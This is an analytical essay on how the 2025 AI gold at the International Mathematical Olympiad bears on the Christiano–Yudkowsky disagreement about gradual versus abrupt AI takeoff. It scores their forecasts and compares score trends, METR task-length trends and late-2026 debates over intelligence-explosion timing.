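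Christiano also planned a smaller change if AI won gold in only some of the four years and didn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. He gave no figures for this case, but a change half the size of the larger one would have taken his probability of an abrupt takeoff to 40%.

Part of the shift towards expecting an abrupt takeoff should also have happened before July 2025. After DeepMind's silver, Manifold's traders put the chance of a gold at 69%. Anyone who agreed with them and accepted Christiano's figures should already have put the chance of an abrupt takeoff at about 43%, since without a gold it would have been 28%.

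### What Christiano has said since

Christiano looked back at the forecast most fully in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, written in the weeks before the contest. He thought he had overrated the difficulty of tasks in his own field. He also blamed adverse selection, because Yudkowsky had picked out the claim of Christiano's that he most disagreed with. But he attributed most of the gap between his forecast and actual progress to public progress in mathematics having been fast, near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

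He had feared that a traditional theorem prover would succeed on an exam that happened to suit it, and had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems with no standard method. He was right about the hard combinatorics in 2025, when neither company's model solved problem 6. But the results on the other five problems went against him, because language models wrote complete proofs for all of them.

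Christiano confirmed the result, but he does not seem to have published new figures for 2040 or for takeoff in response. His current forecast goes far beyond the changes he announced in 2022, when he put the chance of transformative AI within about eighteen years at 25%. In November 2026 he told Patel that there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within one year if developers did not slow down.

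His reason concerns AI development more than mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that companies are increasingly automating AI development itself, which could rapidly increase the quantity and quality of the work that goes into it. Christiano also sees "very little chance" that the transition will look smooth.

Christiano seems to have meant "orderly" by "smooth", since he was explaining why people would probably need to slow the process down. So he doesn't seem to have adopted Yudkowsky's view, even though the remark sounds that way. In 2021 he already described AI repeatedly doubling the pace of AI research, with each doubling taking less time. Mowshowitz thinks the world Christiano now describes is remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016, apart from the timing.

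In *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it doubled in a single year. That prediction now looks less secure. Output was growing at about 3% a year, so if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and transformed the economy at once, there would be no time for the slower doubling. The prediction would hold only if superintelligence came later or took several years to affect output.

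### What Yudkowsky has said

On *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Yudkowsky said he hoped that he and Christiano would write up how their debate was settled, but no joint account seems to have appeared.

Yudkowsky's general view of takeoff is on record from about the same time. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, argues that AI does not slow down when it reaches human ability. Its main example is Go, where it says programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. MIRI first published the essay in February 2025, so it was not a response to the medal, although it appeared on LessWrong on 5 August, two and a half weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

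Yudkowsky and his co-authors were less definite about dates. They were uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would have been moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Yudkowsky is usually confident about what will happen after AI passes human level, but leaves wide margins on when it will.

### Did Yudkowsky predict the gold?

Many people now remember the wager as a successful prediction by Yudkowsky. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the IMO gold under his name as a "Hit", the only one among five settled forecasts in the September 2026 edition.

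Yudkowsky gave an AI gold medal by 2025 a 16% chance, or odds of about five to one against, so he did not predict it. If forced to answer yes or no in 2021, he should have said no, as Christiano would have. He earned credit for being less sure of that answer than Christiano was, but a person who knew nothing about AI and said 50% would have scored 1.6 bits better than he did.

Yudkowsky's forecast doesn't fit on a list of hits and misses, because he said that an AI gold medal by 2025 probably wouldn't happen but was more likely than other people thought. Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that deep learning would obviously outdo radiologists within five years does fit, and AI Forecast Ledger lists it as a miss because it didn't come true.

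The closest he came was saying that headlines about theorem proving in 2023 and a solved IMO Grand Challenge in 2024 would not surprise him. He could easily imagine that future, but he did not expect it.

Yudkowsky took 8% from Metaculus and doubled it to get his probability that an AI would win gold by 2025. He didn't work it out from his theory of takeoff. He doubled the number because he distrusts confident claims about what AI can't do soon, and somebody can share that distrust without believing anything in particular about takeoff. Treating his forecast as a result of the theory therefore makes the medal look like stronger evidence for the theory than it is.

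### The case for abrupt progress

The forecasters who left the most room for surprises did best. Superforecasters had put the chance of a gold medal at 2.3%, Christiano at 8%, Yudkowsky at 16%, and one of Christiano's readers at 30%. The same pattern has held since. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Someone who took what these leaders expected within six months and predicted it would take six to eighteen would have done well.

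The people who said "not yet" have fared badly over the past few years, as Yudkowsky warned them in 2021. But a gradualist who had predicted a steeper curve would have done just as well as someone who expected jumps. Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, correctly expected steady progress but underestimated its speed. In March 2025 he predicted steady gains from larger training runs, reinforcement learning, longer thinking time and better software for running models as agents. All four kept producing gains, but his figures for what the existing trend implied by the end of 2026 were still too low.

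The method was a surprise too. Burnham had thought AlphaProof, the formal prover, far more likely to win gold than a language model. In *thebayesian’s shortform* (2025), the LessWrong user thebayesian wrote that gold for DeepMind should hardly change anybody's mind, because the exam was easy and the previous year's system might plausibly have won gold on it. The user was puzzled that an ordinary reasoning model had won gold for OpenAI. One possible explanation was that this model was only slightly better than o3, OpenAI's public reasoning model, and gained more from a very large amount of computing.

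The claim about the previous year's system is doubtful. That system would have needed to solve problem 1, a combinatorics problem, and AlphaProof solved only a fifth of past combinatorics problems even with its largest compute budget. It would also have needed days. But many people shared thebayesian's surprise about language models, which supports the general view that people are bad at predicting how AI will succeed.

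The outcome counts less for Yudkowsky in particular, because he didn't foresee the method either. In 2021 he discussed theorem provers that lacked one idea. Christiano had said in the same thread that he expected systems trained to imitate people to do better than theorem proving, and Yudkowsky had replied that he might be more optimistic about theorem proving than Christiano was. The models that won gold began by learning from human writing. OpenAI credited the final gains to reinforcement learning, which is not imitation, so Christiano was only partly right about the method, though closer than Yudkowsky.

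DeepMind's 2024 result is better evidence for Yudkowsky's view than the gold. He had suspected that theorem proving was in the state computer Go was in just before AlphaGo. DeepMind then built AlphaProof, which combined a search like the one in its Go programs with a network trained on millions of machine-translated problems. AlphaProof more than doubled the best published score on miniF2F, which had been rising slowly, and that breaks the trend by almost any standard. The timing also resembles the future he had imagined, in which AI made headlines in 2023 and won gold in 2024, though each came about a year late.

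Yudkowsky had also guessed that gradualists would explain such a result by pointing to the size of the new model. They can now make roughly that argument, because DeepMind spent heavily in a field that had attracted very little money.

But Christiano had pointed to the low spending in November 2021, three years before the event, and again in his list of what a gold would not test, so his explanation isn't an excuse made up afterward. It still doesn't address Yudkowsky's larger worry that the last step to very powerful AI might also come from an area where few people have been working.

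### The case for gradual progress

When Christiano listed what a gold could not test, he assumed that a theorem prover would win it. In 2025 language models won it instead, and they attract more money and researchers than anything else in AI. The gold was therefore a better test of his rule about crowded fields than he had expected, and the rule did fairly well.

OpenAI and DeepMind announced the same score two days apart, and both had solved the same five problems. A week later Harmonic, a much smaller company, announced formal proofs of those five. If one group had found a trick that the rest of the industry had missed, it should have been alone for a while. Brown, of OpenAI, said DeepMind's approach was a bit different from OpenAI's, which suggests that more than one approach could earn gold by then.

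OpenAI had also been aiming for an IMO gold for years. Sonya Huang, who interviewed OpenAI's team for Sequoia Capital, recalled that the goal was on Sam Altman's slides when he pitched the company to her firm in 2021, and that it had seemed really far away. Cotra had argued that jumps come in things that nobody has been trying to improve, such as the altitude record before the aeroplane. By that argument, a jump at the IMO was no longer likely.

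Some evidence from inside OpenAI favours Yudkowsky's side. Brown described Wei's method as a research idea that few people had believed in, and said that the result surprised many of the company's own researchers, who normally know months before anyone else what its best models can do. Wei himself had thought gold in 2025 very unlikely. A three-person team with an unfashionable idea closely resembles Yudkowsky's story of the Wright brothers. But DeepMind got the same score in the same week without that team, which weakens this reading. Even so, the progress at both companies looked abrupt to outsiders, because nobody who used only public models in June 2025 had seen anything close to gold.

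The scores support either side, depending on whether one counts solutions that took longer than the contest allows. DeepMind earned 28 points in 2024, DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 in 2025, and RedNote and Huawei each earned 42 in 2026, a gradual rise of seven points a year. But DeepMind spent days on three of its four solutions in 2024. Within the contest's time limit, it would have earned 7 points that year and then risen to 35 in 2025.

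The same problem arose over Go in 2021, since AlphaGo was on trend when measured in stones and AlphaGo Zero was about ten years ahead when measured in Elo points. Both ways of counting are honest. The time limit matters for judging whether AI can do what a contestant does, and matters less for judging whether it can find the proof at all. The score without a time limit is more useful for warning people about what is coming, because more efficient methods and more chips usually cut the time needed from days to hours before long.

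A third measure is how long the problems take the best human solvers. In OpenAI's announcement, Wei compared four tests this way. Those solvers need about six seconds for a school word problem, one minute for a harder contest question with a short answer, ten minutes for a question on an American qualifying exam, and a hundred minutes for an IMO problem. Models had mastered the tests in that order. Wei's colleague Sheryl Hsu noted that going from 12% on the qualifying exam to IMO gold had taken about fifteen months.

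Software work shows a similar climb. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, this length doubled about every three and a half months in 2025. At that rate a tenfold increase takes just under a year, so a model that can handle ten-minute problems should handle hundred-minute problems a year later. Hsu's fifteen months is slightly slower.

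Wei chose his four tests after the event, and Yudkowsky would object, as he did about Go, that people can nearly always find a scale on which a surprising advance looks gradual. METR's measure is less open to this objection because it existed before the contest, though it is based on software tasks rather than proofs.

The software trend hasn't stayed steady either. Redwood Research reports a big jump at the start of 2026, though it warns that the measurement was unreliable, and says two generations of models in a row beat the report author's expectations. One such surprise is to be expected from a noisy trend, but two in the same direction look more like acceleration. Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected AI progress to speed up as AI began to help with AI research, so acceleration doesn't favour either of them until it becomes too steep for anyone to react to.

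Burnham's view that the new models were mainly more reliable than earlier ones also favours gradual progress. Writing for Epoch AI, he added that the failure on problem 6 ruled out only extremely rapid progress. The 2025 result could therefore count against a forecast that AI would go straight from silver to a perfect score, but it fits almost any slower jump.

In the LessWrong thread *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, one commenter wrote that the headline result was obviously going to happen and should not change the mind of anyone paying attention. Another, who had been fairly confident that DeepMind would be first, replied that knowing an event will come is very different from knowing when, and from which company. The reply is right, and it applies to the wager too, because Christiano and Yudkowsky both believed that an AI would win gold eventually and disagreed only about the next four years.

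### Sooner or more sudden?

Much of the argument about the result treats two claims as one: that AI reached gold sooner than expected, and that it got there more suddenly than expected. If the best AI had scored 10, 20, 28 and 35 points at the four contests from 2022 to 2025, progress would have been gradual. If it had scored 0, 0, 0 and 35, progress would have been abrupt. Yudkowsky would win the wager in both cases. If an AI instead gained 3 points every year and reached 35 in the 2030s, progress would again be gradual, but Christiano would win.

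The wager was about a date, so the result bears directly on "sooner". It bears on "more suddenly" only to the extent that a person already thinks the two are connected. Christiano saw a moderate connection, as his implied 13% and 6% show, but for someone who sees none, the medal is not evidence about takeoff.

People get confused about how the outcome bears on this question because of the position each man appeared to hold in 2021. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* said they had lost track of which models of AI had produced the disagreement, and suggested that people conflate slow timelines with a smooth takeoff because Christiano seemed to believe in both. Anyone who thought of him as simply expecting slow progress would count a fast result against everything he believed, but he had always argued that gradual progress brings large effects sooner.

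In September 2021, Christiano offered to forecast how long AI would take to go from the level of a median high school student to that of an IMO medallist. Such a forecast would have tested whether progress was abrupt or gradual, regardless of when AI reached the medallist's level. Neither man gave a number, so nobody can score them on it.

AI took roughly four and a half years to cross the whole range of IMO ability, from solving the occasional easy problem in early 2022 to perfect scores in July 2026. According to *The Problem*, Go programs crossed the range of professional players in one year.

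Research mathematics can show how far past the students a system has gone, which the IMO can't do because its maximum score is 42 points. By the middle of 2026, a year after the first gold, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved open problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for years. Few people would have expected a student with a gold medal to do that within a year. Mathematicians also contributed to much of the AI work on open problems, so it is hard to say when AI alone passed them. Even so, AI went through the upper part of the human range in mathematics very quickly, as Yudkowsky expects it to do in general. But it had also been improving quickly before it got there, which fits Christiano's expectation that AI will pass people at about the same rate it was already improving.

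The practical reason to care which of them is right is warning time, and the IMO evidence on this is mixed. In 2022, three years before it happened, the superforecasters nearly ruled out a gold by 2025. After the silver in 2024, the market put the chance at 69%. So a weaker system came first, as gradual progress requires, and it changed people's minds. But it came only a year before the gold, and three days before the exam the market was back below 50%. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's claim that nobody can reliably rule out an achievement more than about two years ahead.

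Forecasters found the next step easier to predict. In November 2021, Christiano had given a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at any of four IMOs. Once there was a gold to extrapolate from, doing so the following year looked like a modest goal. *Hurtling through 2026*, a list of milestones for that year, put solving the hardest problem of the 2026 IMO at the low end of one of its ranges, and AI systems solved it in July.

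### The disagreement in late 2026

People who follow AI closely still disagree about takeoff, though they now argue about much nearer dates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo, known for a detailed scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, and Ege Erdil, who has long argued for a slower transition. Patel asked how likely it was that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said around 20% and Kokotajlo said more than 50%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

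Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that the difference between their probabilities was not huge, but it would make a far better bet than the Olympiad did. If Kokotajlo's probability is taken to be 50%, he would gain 1.3 bits against Erdil if an explosion happened before 2029, and Erdil would gain 0.7 if it did not. Either man could gain a substantial amount, and the bet would be on takeoff itself. It shares a drawback with Christiano's growth bet, which is that such an explosion might leave nobody able to update on it.
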